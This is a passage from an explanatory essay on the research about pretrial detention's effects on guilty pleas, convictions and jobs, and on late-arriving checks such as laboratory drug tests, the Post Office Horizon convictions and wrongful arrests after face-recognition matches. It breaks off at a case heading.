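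The calculation also assumes that a stricter magistrate is at least as strict as a more lenient one with every defendant. That isn't true across offences in Philadelphia, where the magistrate who is most lenient on shoplifting is the strictest on robbery. Stevenson therefore measures strictness separately by offence, criminal record, race and gender, and lets it change over time. She also leaves each defendant's own case out of the strictness measure used for that defendant, so that the case's outcome can't influence the measure.

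The answer applies to borderline defendants, those whom some magistrates would hold and others would release. In Philadelphia, many of them stay in jail because they lack a small amount of money. Defendants with bail of $500 or less needed to pay at most $50 to get out, but only 51% paid within three days, and a quarter were still in jail when their case ended.

### What the courts' own records show

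Stevenson applied this method to 331,615 criminal cases that began between 2006 and 2013. Detention raised the chance of conviction by 6.6 percentage points. Most of the increase came from a 5.3-point rise in guilty pleas among people who would otherwise have been acquitted, had their charges dropped, or entered a programme that let them avoid conviction. Detained defendants also received about 140 more days of incarceration.

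About half of all defendants were convicted, so an increase of 6.6 percentage points is a relative increase of 13%, the figure in Stevenson's abstract. Some later reviews misreport it as 13 percentage points, which doubles the effect.

Dobbie, Goldin and Yang found a larger effect in a study of more than 420,000 defendants in Philadelphia and Miami. Release after the bail hearing lowered the chance of conviction by 14 percentage points and of a guilty plea by 10.8, according to the American Economic Association's *Guilty until proven innocent* (2018). In New York City, Leslie and Pope found that detention raised the chance of conviction by 13 points and of a guilty plea by 10, according to Dominguez and Lazcano's *The Effects of Pretrial Detention on Sentencing Outcomes* (2025). The same paper gives Stevenson's final published estimates as 6.2 and 4.7 points, slightly lower than her first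 ones.

Detention could matter most for minor charges, where pleading guilty often lets a detained defendant go home, because courts routinely offer probation or a sentence equal to the time already served. Heaton, Mayson and Stevenson (2016), in *The Downstream Consequences of Misdemeanor Pretrial Detention*, studied hundreds of thousands of misdemeanour cases in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. More than half of the county's misdemeanour defendants were detained before trial. They were 25% more likely to plead guilty than similar defendants who were released, and 43% more likely to be sentenced to jail.

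Heaton and colleagues compared defendants with the same bail, rather than relying on differences between strict and lenient judges. They controlled for 121 types of offence, criminal history, the judge, and signs of wealth such as postcode. They then checked the result using the timing of arrests, which is partly luck, since people are more likely to have cash for bail at some times than at others. The two approaches gave very similar answers. They also found that comparisons with fewer controls exaggerate the harm from detention, which is a good reason to be suspicious of the older figures.

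| Place | Change in convictions due to detention | Change in guilty pleas | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia | up 6.2 points | up 4.7 points | Dominguez and Lazcano, giving Stevenson's published estimates |
| Philadelphia and Miami | up 14 points | up 10.8 points | American Economic Association, on Dobbie, Goldin and Yang |
| New York City, felonies | up 13 points | up 10 points | Dominguez and Lazcano, on Leslie and Pope |
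| Harris County, misdemeanours | up 14 points | up 25% in relative terms | Heaton and colleagues |

Philadelphia's local rules may explain part of the gap between Stevenson's estimate and the others. Judges there try most felony cases without a jury, and defence lawyers told Stevenson that these trials end in milder sentences. Defendants therefore have less to fear from losing at trial, and pleas produce only about 75% of the city's felony convictions, compared with 90–95% elsewhere. A smaller trial penalty would reduce detention's effect on the decision to plead guilty. But the estimates also cover different borderline defendants, and nobody has separated the two explanations.

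Of every 100 defendants who are in jail only because they were assigned a strict magistrate, about 5 to 11, depending on the study, plead guilty because they are detained. The rest would have pleaded guilty anyway, or don't plead guilty even in jail. This effect is much smaller than the tripling in the laboratory suggests, but American jails admit people about eleven million times a year.

### How quickly people in jail give up

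The Los Angeles Times opinion piece *Plead guilty, go home. Plead not guilty, stay in jail* (2017) describes a man it calls Arthur, whose judge set bail he could not pay. His trial was 30 days away, and by then he would have lost his jobs. He was also afraid of violence in the jail. The prosecutor offered him immediate release if he pleaded guilty, with three years of probation, fines, classes and community labour. Arthur changed his plea and accepted the offer.

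A released defendant can turn down the same offer and see whether a better one comes. Among felony defendants in large American counties between 1990 and 2004, those in jail pleaded guilty 2.86 times faster than those who had been released. In this kind of analysis, "faster" usually refers to the rate at which people still contesting the charge plead guilty. If that rate were 10% a month for released defendants, about 73% of them would still be contesting the charge after three months, compared with about 40% of those in jail.

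Sacks and Ackerman (2012), in *Pretrial Detention and Guilty Pleas*, followed 975 New Jersey cases from start to finish and also found that detained defendants pleaded guilty sooner. Neither result is based on randomly assigned magistrates. Courts may also schedule hearings earlier for people in custody, which gives them an earlier chance to plead. The timing is therefore consistent with people pleading guilty to get out of jail, but faster scheduling alone would produce much the same pattern.

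A quick plea can also make the outcome less accurate, because a plea in the second week closes the case before the defense lawyer has tracked down a witness or the prosecutor has noticed a weakness in the evidence.

### Chile, where prosecutors have less room to bargain

If detention has its effect by making people accept plea deals, that effect should be smaller where deals are harder to offer. Chile restricts plea bargaining to certain offences, and plea procedures settle about 59% of the cases that go to trial there, compared with about 95% in the United States. Dominguez and Lazcano applied the judge-assignment method to 307,875 Chilean cases from 2005 to 2016, in which different judges decided on detention and on the verdict.

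Detention had a larger effect in Chile than in any of the American cities, raising the chance of conviction from 53% to 76%. Most of the increase came from more cases reaching trial. Chilean cases can instead end in a suspension with conditions or an agreement to compensate the victim, and neither counts as a conviction. Detention also ensures that defendants appear for trial, so some of the extra convictions may be of guilty people who would otherwise have stayed away, rather than people who gave up a good case.

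In July 2016 Chile extended the plea procedure to robbery. Detention raised robbery convictions by 17 percentage points before the change and by 36 afterwards. The effect barely changed for theft (from 26 to 28 points) or for other crimes (from 20 to 19). This is roughly what one would expect if plea bargaining strengthens detention's effect on convictions. But the same law lengthened sentences for robbery and made it harder to avoid a trial, and Dominguez and Lazcano can't fully separate the effects of these changes. Their combined model puts the increase in detention's effect on robbery convictions at 29 points, while the separate estimates imply 19, so the size of the increase is less certain than its direction.

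Detention seems to raise convictions in several ways, and plea bargaining is probably one of them. Evidence from Chile makes it harder to claim that the only reason is that people plead guilty to go home.

### Innocent people and people who would have won

None of the court studies has data on which defendants were innocent. Stevenson comes closest by grouping crimes by how strong the evidence tends to be. For drink-driving, drugs and illegal guns, where the evidence is hard to dispute, detention had small effects that could be due to chance. For assault, vandalism and burglary, where the evidence is more open to dispute, detention raised guilty pleas by 7 percentage points, a relative increase of 30%, and added 18 months to the average sentence. Wrongful convictions are probably more common in the second group, so innocent people may be among those who pleaded guilty because they were detained.

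But a guilty person also has a good chance of acquittal if the evidence against him is weak. Stevenson points out that release may improve that chance, because the defendant can delay the case until witnesses forget or, in the worst case, threaten them or destroy evidence. Detention would then lead to some correct convictions that release would have prevented.

Direct evidence shows that at least some people who plead guilty under this pressure are innocent. By the time of a 2015 report, the National Registry of Exonerations had counted 71 people cleared in Harris County drug cases since 2014, all of whom had pleaded guilty. According to Dervan and colleagues, the Registry explained that most such defendants faced months in jail before trial and years more if they lost. Like the Innocence Project's count, this one doesn't measure how common false guilty pleas are.

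To judge a correction channel, we also need to know whether the people who gave up would have won. The extra guilty pleas that Stevenson found came from people who, whatever they had done, would have avoided conviction by waiting, but jail led them to give up. If people gave up on an appeals office in the same way, it would receive fewer appeals, and its overturn rate might even fall as people with winnable cases dropped out. The office could easily conclude that its first decisions were improving.

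### Whether this applies outside jail

Whether these results apply to a refused benefit or treatment depends on why detention leads to guilty pleas. The obvious reason is that pleading guilty gets people out of jail. That reason doesn't apply where dropping an appeal won't restore what was refused. But Stevenson also found signs of an effect in serious cases, where a guilty plea was unlikely to avoid prison, though her estimates there are less precise. She suggests that people who have already lost a job or a home have less to protect by fighting the charges. Jail also makes it harder to collect evidence and speak privately with a lawyer, and may make people more pessimistic about their chances. A claimant without income could face similar difficulties. If her phone company cuts her off, she may miss a call from the agency asking for another document, and her appeal may lapse even though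 she never decided to drop it.

A criminal defendant who does nothing is still contesting the charge and has to plead guilty to give up, whereas a person whose benefits stop gives up by not appealing before a deadline. Anyone too ill, busy or discouraged to appeal therefore counts as accepting the decision, so evidence from criminal courts could understate how many people give up in an ordinary appeals process, even though jail puts far more pressure on each defendant. Defendants are also more likely to have a lawyer, which could help or hurt them, since the rate of false pleas in the experiments ranged from 4% to 58% depending on the adviser.

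These studies compare waiting in jail with waiting at home, not long waits with short ones. So they also don't show how much it would help to shorten a queue, for example if an agency cut its processing time from 60 days to 30 but left claimants without money in the meantime. The closest equivalent to pretrial release in an appeals system is interim protection. The American results suggest that making the wait bearable keeps some people from giving up, even if the court gets no faster.

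An agency could use the same method to test whether losing payments leads people to drop their appeals. If caseworkers on a rota decide who keeps their payments during an appeal, some will be more generous than others, and researchers can check whether claimants assigned to the stricter ones drop more appeals. An automated system that applies the same rule to everyone lacks this variation, but it may have a cut-off that researchers can use instead. Suppose claimants with a fraud score below 70 keep their payments while they appeal, and those at 70 or above lose them. People who score 69 and 70 are nearly identical, so if those at 70 abandon many more appeals, the loss of income is the likely reason.

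## How harm grows while a person waits

The formula for the towed car assigns the same cost, w, to every day of waiting. That works for bus fares, but some losses come all at once and others get worse as they go on. A correction that arrives in half the time may therefore prevent half the harm, all of it or none.

Suppose police arrest a man because software wrongly matched his face to a suspect's, and a judge holds him in jail. His job paid $100 a day. His landlord will evict him on day 20 unless he pays the rent. He has a $1,000 loan that grows by 1% a day while he isn't repaying it, and his mother's funeral is on the afternoon of his arrest.

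| Pattern | What he loses | Loss after t days | Release on day 3 | Release on day 30 | Release on day 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Wages | $100 × t | Stops the loss at $300 | Stops it at $3,000 | Stops it at $30,000 |
| Sudden | His flat | Nothing before day 20, the flat from then on | Saves the flat | Too late | Too late |
| Compounding | Growth of the debt, then credit, then housing | $1,000 × (1.01^t − 1), plus what follows from it | Stops the growth at $30 | Stops it at $348, perhaps before he defaults | The debt has grown by $18,788, and landlords who check his credit turn him down |
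| Immediate | The funeral | All of it on day 0 | Saves nothing | Saves nothing | Saves nothing |

Steady harm grows by the same amount every day. Sudden harm happens all at once on a particular date. With compounding harm, each loss causes further losses. The Open Society Justice Initiative's *The Hidden Cost of Pretrial Detention*, a campaign group's account, lists lost jobs, sold possessions and evictions among the costs to detainees, and each of these makes the next more likely. Immediate harm is complete as soon as the decision takes effect.

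Releasing the man one day sooner always saves him $100 in wages, but it saves his flat only if it moves his release from day 20 to day 19. For the loan, avoiding the fourth day saves about $10, and avoiding the 300th saves about $196.

An average waiting time can therefore hide a lot of harm. If one court releases everyone in his position after 30 days, and another releases half after 10 days and half after 50, the average wait and the average loss of wages are the same. But everyone at the first court loses their flat, while only half do at the second. Debt grows slightly more at the second court, by an average of $375 instead of $348, because it grows faster towards the end of a long wait.

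### Work after detention

People detained before trial can lose a job suddenly, rather than losing wages steadily, and release on day 3 doesn't bring the job back. *The US Pretrial System* (Dobbie and Yang, 2021) quotes a public defender, from the *New York Times*, who said that her office's clients do service work where "if you're gone for a day, you lose your job". Others lose a bed in a shelter because they miss the curfew.

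The best evidence on what happens later comes from the Philadelphia and Miami study that found the large effect on guilty pleas. In *The Effects of Pre-Trial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment*, Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2016) matched court records to tax records and again relied on the chance assignment of bail judges, which supports causal conclusions about borderline defendants.

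Dobbie and Yang (2021) report the final results, covering more than 300,000 defendants, in *The Economic Costs of Pretrial Detention*. Three to four years after the bail hearing, detention had lowered the chance of having a formal job by 9.4 percentage points, or about a quarter. It had lowered the chance of receiving the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers, by 10.5 points, or 45%. The chance of receiving unemployment insurance also fell by 1.3 points, but that could easily be due to chance.

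The employment result is uncertain. Its standard error is 5.7 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 21 points to a rise of about 2. The interval for the tax credit is also wide, though it excludes zero. Dobbie and colleagues reasonably call the findings on work and benefits "suggestive evidence".

Dobbie and Yang also say that three days in jail cost a defendant an average of $29,000 over a working life. They reach this figure by assuming that yearly losses of $948 in earnings, $293 in unemployment insurance and $209 in tax credit continue throughout the person's career. None of these losses is statistically distinguishable from zero at the usual 5% level. The study also compared people released within three days with everyone held longer, some of them for much longer, so $29,000 isn't the cost of three days, and we can't use it to work out what a release on day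 4 would have saved compared with one on day 300.

How much harm a late correction can prevent depends partly on why detention damages people's careers. In *Comments and Discussion*, the economist Conrad Miller (2021) separates the immediate loss of a job from the effect of a criminal record on later job applications. He thinks the record explains much of the long-run damage. He cites research by Mueller-Smith and Schnepel on defendants who could avoid a conviction by completing probation. Their punishment was no lighter than other defendants', but without the conviction they did much better in the job market. If Miller is right, a late correction can still prevent much of the harm, provided it comes before the person pleads guilty.

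### People whom the court never convicted

In *Pretrial Detention and the Costs of System Overreach*, Wakefield and Andersen (2020) used Danish records to identify 2,797 cases between 1995 and 2010 in which the authorities held a man for at least a week and no conviction followed. These men spent an average of 1.7 months in custody. Wakefield and Andersen compared them with men who were convicted but never jailed, over the three years before and after each case.

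The share of unconvicted men with earnings from work in a typical month fell by about 10 points, from 72.4% before detention to 62.5% afterwards. Among the men with a conviction but no jail, it fell by about 5 points, from 76.9% to 71.6%. After adjusting for age, education, criminal history and other differences, Wakefield and Andersen put the extra fall at about 6 points for detainees in general, and found no clear sign that avoiding a conviction made it smaller. Detention also eliminated the earnings growth seen in the comparison group, about $109 a month.

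This is hard to explain if the criminal record causes most of the harm. The unconvicted men had no new conviction for an employer to find, and Danish criminal records aren't widely available to the public anyway. Wakefield and Andersen suspect that separation from work and family is responsible. Conditions in detention may also matter, since Danish detainees can spend up to 23 hours a day alone in a cell.

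But the Danish men were not jailed at random. The calculation assumes that their careers would otherwise have followed the same course as those of the comparison group, and some of them may already have been drifting out of work when the police arrested them. Wakefield and Andersen call their results "fundamentally descriptive". The American study has a better design, though its numbers are less precise. Both studies found effects in the same direction, which is more convincing than either result alone.

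The Danish study also found that, among men who lived with a partner beforehand, unconvicted detainees had 1.29 times the comparison group's risk of moving out. For men living with their children, the figure was 1.25. About 70% of the comparison group still lived with the same partner three years later. If the higher risk applied throughout those three years, the share for the detained men would be about 63%. Detention had no visible effect on the overall share of men living with a partner or with their children, because other men moved in with someone new.

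Among Danes whom the courts eventually convicted, the median time from charge to ruling was 64 days for detainees and 112 days for people at home. The detainees still fared worse, so longer waits do not explain the difference. The length of a wait is a poor guide to its harm unless we also know what people lose while they wait.

### The end of the three-day rule

For some years, many Americans working on bail believed that jail began to do harm after about three days. The idea came from a 2013 analysis of Kentucky data by Lowenkamp, VanNostrand and Holsinger, which found that people held longer than that missed more court dates and were arrested more often before their cases ended. The three-day distinction influenced policy in many parts of the United States, according to a summary on the National Institute of Corrections website.

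The original data recorded time in jail too crudely to support such a precise limit. *The Hidden Costs of Pretrial Detention Revisited* (2022) used time-stamped records of 1,487,107 Kentucky bookings from 2009 to 2018 to count hours. Compared with people released within 24 hours, those held for one day had 1.24 times the risk of a new arrest before their case ended. The risk was 1.29 times as high after two days, 1.45 times after three, and about 1.4 to 1.6 times for longer stays of up to 19 days. If 10% of people released within 24 hours were arrested again, so would be about 12% of those held for one day and 14% or 15% of those held for three.

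So the risk was already higher after a single day, and the old rule had wrongly reassured judges about short stays. The link with missed court dates appeared for some lengths of stay but not others. The study recommends abandoning the rule and releasing people sooner.

The curve looks like sudden harm, with most of the increase in the first three days and little after that. If detention causes the increase, cutting a stay from 19 days to 10 would barely reduce later arrests, while cutting it from three days to a few hours would reduce them a lot. But these are correlations. Although the analysis controls for the charge, a measure of each person's risk and several other factors, people with savings and relatives they can reach tend to leave jail first. The people still inside by day 3 may have less support, which could explain both the increase in later arrests and why the curve flattens once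 most of this sorting is over.

DeMichele, Silver and Labrecque (2025), in *Locked up and awaiting trial*, tried harder to deal with this problem. Among people in three counties who were released before trial, they compared those held for more than a week with those held for a day or less. The longer stay raised the odds of missing court or being arrested by roughly 50%, and the odds of conviction by 36%. If 20% of the people held for a day or less missed a court date, 50% higher odds would mean that about 27% of those held for more than a week did. A conviction rate of 50% would rise to about 58%. Stays of more than one day and more than three days also had bad effects, which fits the decision to drop the three-day rule.

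An earlier version of the paper, which covers 16,232 people and has slightly different results, explains the method. DeMichele and colleagues gave extra weight to people in each group who resembled the other group, then compared how much each group's outcomes had changed from before the jail stay to after it. This is better than a plain comparison, but it still relies on recorded differences, and judges often hold people because they expect them to miss court. The study also had no lifetime arrest records, so its "before" measure for new arrests was past convictions, which are not quite the same thing. Its results deserve more weight than Kentucky's and less than those based on bail judges.

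### What detention prevents

DeMichele and colleagues counted missed hearings and new arrests only after people left jail. That is the right way to measure how a week in jail affects someone, but it leaves out the main purpose of detention, which is to prevent people from missing court or committing crimes while they are held.

The Philadelphia and Miami study covers the periods before and after a case ends. In *The US Pretrial System*, Dobbie and Yang report that detention lowered the chance of missing court by 15.6 percentage points and the chance of a new arrest before the case ended by 18.9 points. It then raised the chance of an arrest after the case by 12.1 points, perhaps because people who had lost their jobs turned to crime. Over both periods combined, Dobbie and colleagues detected no effect on future crime. Arrests are also an imperfect measure of crime committed.

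Even so, detention protects some people in the first few months, and a fair account of delay has to include them. A robbery next year doesn't cancel out one prevented this year for the person who would have been the victim. Dobbie and Yang describe a rough attempt at such an account, which adds up the costs of running the jail, catching people who miss court, crime before and after the case, and lost earnings. By that estimate, detaining a typical borderline defendant costs society between $55,143 and $99,124 more than it saves. The total leaves out any crimes that the threat of detention deters, which would lower it, and the loss of freedom itself, which would raise it.

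Only about 13% of defendants in the study were borderline, and they were much more likely than others to face minor or nonviolent charges. The economist Justin Wolfers, commenting alongside Miller, reasonably objects to using results like these to judge the abolition of cash bail, which would also release people whom even lenient judges now hold. But for the borderline group, there may be cheaper ways to get the same benefits. Dobbie and Yang cite research in which text-message reminders sharply reduced missed court dates, which suggests that many people simply forget.

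*Court Delays and Criminal Recidivism* (Andersen, 2023), one of the few studies of delay itself, used a Danish reform to study the time between charge and ruling. It found that people tended to commit less crime during that time, which suggests that a pending case restrains people somewhat even when they wait at home. Longer delays did not increase the number of people who reoffended, but they did affect how many crimes those people committed.

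The same accounting applies to a fraud model that stops benefits. Suppose it stops 100 payments of $800 a month, 60 of them to people who aren't entitled to the money. Each month of delay saves taxpayers $48,000 in improper payments but also withholds $32,000 from the 40 people who are entitled to it. An agency that looks only at its budget will count the full $80,000 as a saving, while looking only at the 40 would leave out the real benefit to taxpayers. That benefit grows by the same amount each month, but the harm to the 40 can rise suddenly, because some of them may be a week away from eviction.

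### What money can restore

Of the four losses in the table, money can repay the wages in full. It can also clear the debt, if it covers the growth as well as the original $1,000. It can pay the deposit on another flat, though perhaps not near the same school. The man has also lost his freedom, which is harder to value in money.

For *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, Megan Stevenson, who carried out the Philadelphia bail study, and the law professor Sandra Mayson asked people to compare time in jail with being the victim of a crime. The median respondent rated one day in jail as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery, and a month as bad as an aggravated assault. Answers were similar across race, gender and class, and among people who had experienced jail or crime. The choice was imaginary, however, and half the respondents thought jail less bad than the median suggests.

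The comparison lets us weigh the harm of detention against the crime it prevents without using dollars. Stevenson and Mayson report that, in studies of one widely used risk assessment tool, even the highest-risk defendants had only a 2.5% chance of being arrested for a violent offence within a month. A court would have to jail 40 of them for a month to prevent one such arrest. If each of those months is as bad as an aggravated assault, the court does about 40 times as much harm as it prevents. Some violent crimes never lead to an arrest, so the true ratio is lower, but only a very large undercount would reverse the result.

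Stevenson and Mayson deliberately avoid dollar values. Asking what people would pay for freedom is misleading, partly because the answer depends on how much money they have. The Philadelphia defendants who stayed in jail because they lacked $50 for bail were poor, and their failure to pay doesn't show that they valued their freedom at less than $50. Detainees in the Philadelphia and Miami study had an average formal income of $4,524 in the year before their arrest, or about $12 a day.

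Compensation based on lost wages has the same flaw. In Bernalillo County, New Mexico, prosecutors dropped the charges in 37% of the cases where judges had granted their requests for detention. By then, the defendants had spent a median of 120 days in jail, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Pretrial Research in 2025 Covers Broad Array of System Practices*. Dropped charges don't prove innocence, but an innocent person with the average income from Philadelphia and Miami would get about $1,490 for 120 days of lost wages. By the median answer in the survey, 120 days in jail is worse than an aggravated assault.

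Federal law allows more compensation for people wrongly convicted of federal crimes, generally up to $50,000 for each year of imprisonment. That is about $137 a day, or roughly $16,400 for 120 days. But it doesn't cover people whose charges prosecutors drop before trial, and more than 40% of detainees in Philadelphia and Miami were never convicted. People in that position usually have to sue for compensation, which means another wait.

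A payment also can't undo what the person missed. *The Initial Collateral Consequences of Pretrial Detention* (Bergin, Ropac and Randolph, 2022) reports that nearly a quarter of participants said their arrest or detention had made them miss at least one important family event. A higher daily rate would be fairer to people who are detained and might make officials more careful about whom they hold, but the man in the table would still have missed his mother's funeral. He could have been there only if someone had checked the software's match before the police arrested him.

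## Checks that arrive after the plea or the arrest: drug tests, accounting software and face recognition

Police often get a quick but possibly wrong answer well before a reliable one. A roadside drug test changes colour in minutes, and face-recognition software can suggest a name in seconds. A laboratory analysis or a check of someone's alibi can take days or weeks. If police arrest someone or a prosecutor offers a plea deal based on the quick answer, the person may already be in jail or convicted when the reliable one arrives.

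A check that comes after a guilty plea or an arrest is too late to prevent the harm, even if the check is perfect. The clearest records come from Harris County, Texas, which kept testing drugs after defendants had pleaded guilty and so found many mistakes that would have stayed hidden elsewhere. Detention there also made people more likely to plead guilty to minor charges.

### Guilty pleas before the laboratory result

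The roadside drug test is a cheap chemical kit that uses no AI. It contains cobalt thiocyanate, which turns blue when it touches cocaine. It also turns blue with 80 other compounds, including methadone, some acne medicines and several household cleaners, according to ABA Journal's *298 Texas drug suspects pleaded guilty before lab tests*. By mid-2016 the district attorney's office had audited drug cases going back to 2004 and found 298 people who had pleaded guilty to possession before the laboratory found no drugs in their samples. Many of them couldn't pay bail and pleaded guilty to get out of jail sooner.

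L.J. Scott Jr., the chemist who developed the test, told the news organisation ProPublica that an innocent person is "probably not going to plead". The 298 cases are strong evidence against this. Some of these people may have believed they were carrying real drugs, because a buyer can't be sure what a dealer has put in the bag. They were still innocent of possessing an illegal drug, but they had no reason to doubt the test, so they would have badly overestimated their chance of being convicted at trial.

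In Harold Monroe's case, the reliable answer almost arrived in time. Possley (2017), writing for the National Registry of Exonerations, gives the dates.

| Date | What happened | Days since arrest |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April 2014 | Houston police arrest Monroe after a substance tests positive for cocaine | 0 |
| 10 April 2014 | He pleads guilty and gets 90 days in jail | 3 |
| 16 April 2014 | The police laboratory finds no illegal drugs and reports this to the district attorney's office | 9 |
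| October 2016 | A petition asks the courts to set the conviction aside | About 920 |
| 7 December 2016 | The Texas Court of Criminal Appeals vacates the conviction | 975 |
| 4 January 2017 | Prosecutors dismiss the charge | 1,003 |

The laboratory took nine days, and the rest of the system took another 994. If someone in the district attorney's office had acted on the report at once, Monroe could have avoided up to 81 of his 90 days. But his report and hundreds like it went unnoticed for many months. Once he had pleaded guilty, prosecutors had no upcoming trial that would make them open the file.

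Monroe would have done much better to wait, but a defendant in his position can't know that. Suppose a man who can't pay bail is certain that his powder is harmless and that prosecutors will drop the charge when the laboratory confirms it. If the plea offer is 90 days in jail and the result takes nine days, he should wait. But if the laboratory has a four-month backlog, he gets out a month sooner by pleading guilty, even though he knows the charge would eventually be dropped.

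Houston police arrested George Reyes in February 2013 with 20 doses that tested positive for LSD. He pleaded guilty six weeks later and got ten months. Possley (2015) reports that the laboratory didn't test the doses until October 2014, after he had served his sentence.

A laboratory with a backlog has a sensible reason to test samples from closed cases last. In an open case, a court is waiting for the result and the prosecutor may need it to prove the charge. After a guilty plea, a delay in testing no longer holds up the case. But this puts innocent people who gave up and pleaded guilty at the back of the queue. It can also make the problem worse, because a long backlog encourages guilty pleas, and each plea makes another sample less urgent.

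Most laboratories don't test these samples at all. That is why Harris County led the country with 48 exonerations in 2016, The Texas Tribune (2017) reports, while Illinois, the state with the next highest total after Texas, had 16. Harris County's total is high because it looked for its mistakes, and doesn't show that it made more of them than other places. ProPublica found that dozens of other cities, including Los Angeles and Philadelphia, also allowed guilty pleas based on a roadside test alone, and a city that never retests the samples would not find these errors.

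Black people made up 20% of Harris County's population but 62% of those cleared of drug crimes there in 2016. Samuel Gross, the senior editor of the study behind these figures, said that Black and white people use illegal drugs at roughly the same rate, and blamed the disparity on heavier policing of Black communities. More searches lead to more roadside tests and more false positives, even if the kit is equally accurate for everyone.

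Harris County later began requiring the laboratory to confirm the result before accepting a guilty plea to a felony drug charge. Under that rule Monroe could not have pleaded guilty on day 3, and the laboratory would have cleared him on day 9. The rule works much less well when the laboratory is slow, because someone who can't pay bail must wait in jail for the result and can no longer get out by pleading guilty. The rule also doesn't cover misdemeanours, although Texas courts often require bail for those too.

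### The Post Office and Horizon

In Britain, faulty accounting software had a similar effect over a much longer period. The Post Office kept its branches' accounts on Horizon, a conventional program supplied by Fujitsu that did not use AI. Errors in the software made money appear to be missing, and between 1999 and 2015 courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in the branches. The Post Office brought most of the prosecutions itself.

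Jo Hamilton ran a village shop and post office in Hampshire. The Post Office charged her with stealing about £36,000, then dropped that charge when she pleaded guilty to false accounting in 2007. She could admit to false accounting because she had signed accounts that she knew didn't balance, and the lesser charge carried less risk of prison. In *Hamilton and others v Post Office Limited* (2021), the Court of Appeal quashed her conviction and 38 others. The court noted that the Post Office's own investigator had found no evidence that she stole anything.

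Parliament cleared most of the remaining defendants with a law in 2024, more than two decades after the first convictions. A laboratory can find out within hours whether a powder is cocaine, but branch managers had no such test for Horizon and could not see most of the data behind its figures. English courts also presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary. Each guilty plea meant the Post Office did not have to defend Horizon's figures at a trial, where the faults might have been discovered sooner.

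### How a face search produces a suspect

Face recognition, unlike the drug kit and Horizon, is AI. The software converts a face into a set of numbers called a template, compares it with the templates of stored photos, and lists the most similar faces with a score for each. Police arrested Robert Dillon, a Florida crab fisherman, after a false match. The *First Amended Complaint* (2026) in his lawsuit explains why the list can mislead. A score of 93% measures how similar two templates are, not the chance that the photos show the same person.

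If the offender's photo isn't in the database, every name the search returns is wrong. A large database also makes lookalikes more likely. Florida's statewide system held more than 38.5 million images in 2022. At a hypothetical rate of one false match per million images, a search of that system would produce about 38.

Police often then show a witness the match in a photo line-up. The software chose the suspect because he resembles the offender, and a witness may well choose him for the same reason, so the witness's choice is not independent evidence. The other photos show people who resemble the suspect, but they usually look less like the offender than he does. According to Dillon's complaint, there have been 15 known wrongful arrests after false matches in the United States, and in more than half of them a witness picked the wrong person from a line-up.

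Some invented numbers show how much this weakens the evidence. Suppose half of all suspects are guilty, and witnesses pick a guilty suspect 60% of the time and an innocent one 15% of the time. A witness's pick then raises the chance that the suspect is guilty from 50% to 80%. If the innocent suspects are all lookalikes and witnesses pick them 50% of the time, a pick raises that chance only to about 55%.

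A bank statement or a work timesheet doesn't have this weakness, because it doesn't depend on what anyone looks like. Face recognition can still be useful if police look for such evidence before they act. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) reports that federal investigators used face recognition after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021 but also gathered phone location data and social media posts, and that the investigation led to more than 1,200 convictions.

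### Four arrests and the evidence that already existed

In Harris County, nobody knew what was in the samples until the laboratory tested them, but in the four face recognition cases below, the evidence that undermined the match existed before the arrest.

| Person | Time in jail | Evidence in their favour | When it existed | What they lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angela Lipps | 163 days, from 14 July to 24 December 2025 | Bank records showing that she was in Tennessee during the frauds in North Dakota | By early May 2025, two months before the arrest | Home, car, dog, holidays with her grandchildren |
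| Jalil Richardson | 86 days: 33 in North Carolina and 53 in Florida | Timesheets showing that he was at work in North Carolina | By April 2025, at least ten months before the arrest | Job, home, car, custody of two children |
| Christopher Gatlin | About 16 months | Video of police steering the only witness | 9 August 2021, five days before the arrest | More than a year with his four children |
| Robert Dillon | One night | His home 300 miles from a restaurant where the suspect was a regular, a facial scar, and no sightings of his cars near the crime | By 12 January 2024, more than six months before the arrest | Income, borrowed bail money, reputation |

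#### Angela Lipps

In April and May 2025 a woman used a fake military identity card to withdraw thousands of dollars from banks around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo ran face-recognition software, which picked out Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee. A Fargo detective compared the bank footage with her driving licence photo and social media accounts, according to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026). Lipps told the television station KVLY that US marshals arrested her at gunpoint while she was babysitting, as reported in WITN's *Grandmother says she was wrongfully put in jail for a crime* (2026).

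*Woman files $10 million lawsuit against City of Fargo and Police detective* (Coen, 2026) reproduces the police department's own timeline. Lipps spent 108 days in jail in Tennessee before her transfer to Fargo. Another 36 days passed before the prosecutor told the detective that she was in custody, and 14 more before police first interviewed her on 19 December. She was released five days later. Her bank records could have resolved the case just as quickly in July.

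The false match may not account for all of her time in Tennessee. ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) reports that, according to her lawsuit, alleged probation violations in an earlier, unrelated case caused part of the delay. In Fargo, she could not pay a $100,000 bond.

It is also unclear who knew about her arrest. The police department says it first learned on 5 December that she was in custody. The Jerusalem Post reports that her lawyers told CNN they had seen an email informing North Dakota authorities on the day of the arrest. Both accounts could be true if the email went to another office, but according to the police timeline, the prosecutor's office knew by 30 October.

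Dave Zibolski, then Fargo's police chief, said in March 2026 that prosecutors had reviewed the investigation and a judge had approved the warrant and Lipps's extradition. "This is the criminal justice system at work," he said. People did make a decision at every stage, but nobody seems to have asked Lipps where she was during the frauds until she had been in jail for five months. Zibolski also admitted his department had made mistakes, including relying too much on the technology. He said the department did not use face recognition itself and would not have allowed West Fargo's software.

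Ratanpal (2026) reports in *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest* that Zibolski apologised to the community but not to Lipps, because the investigation was still open. Police had said only that the new evidence left her involvement uncertain, although they later arrested someone else in connection with the fraud. Prosecutors dismissed the charges "without prejudice", which leaves them free to charge her again, so her release did not fully clear her name. Her lawyers asked for a statement that she had no part in the crime but had not received one by September 2026.

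#### Jalil Richardson

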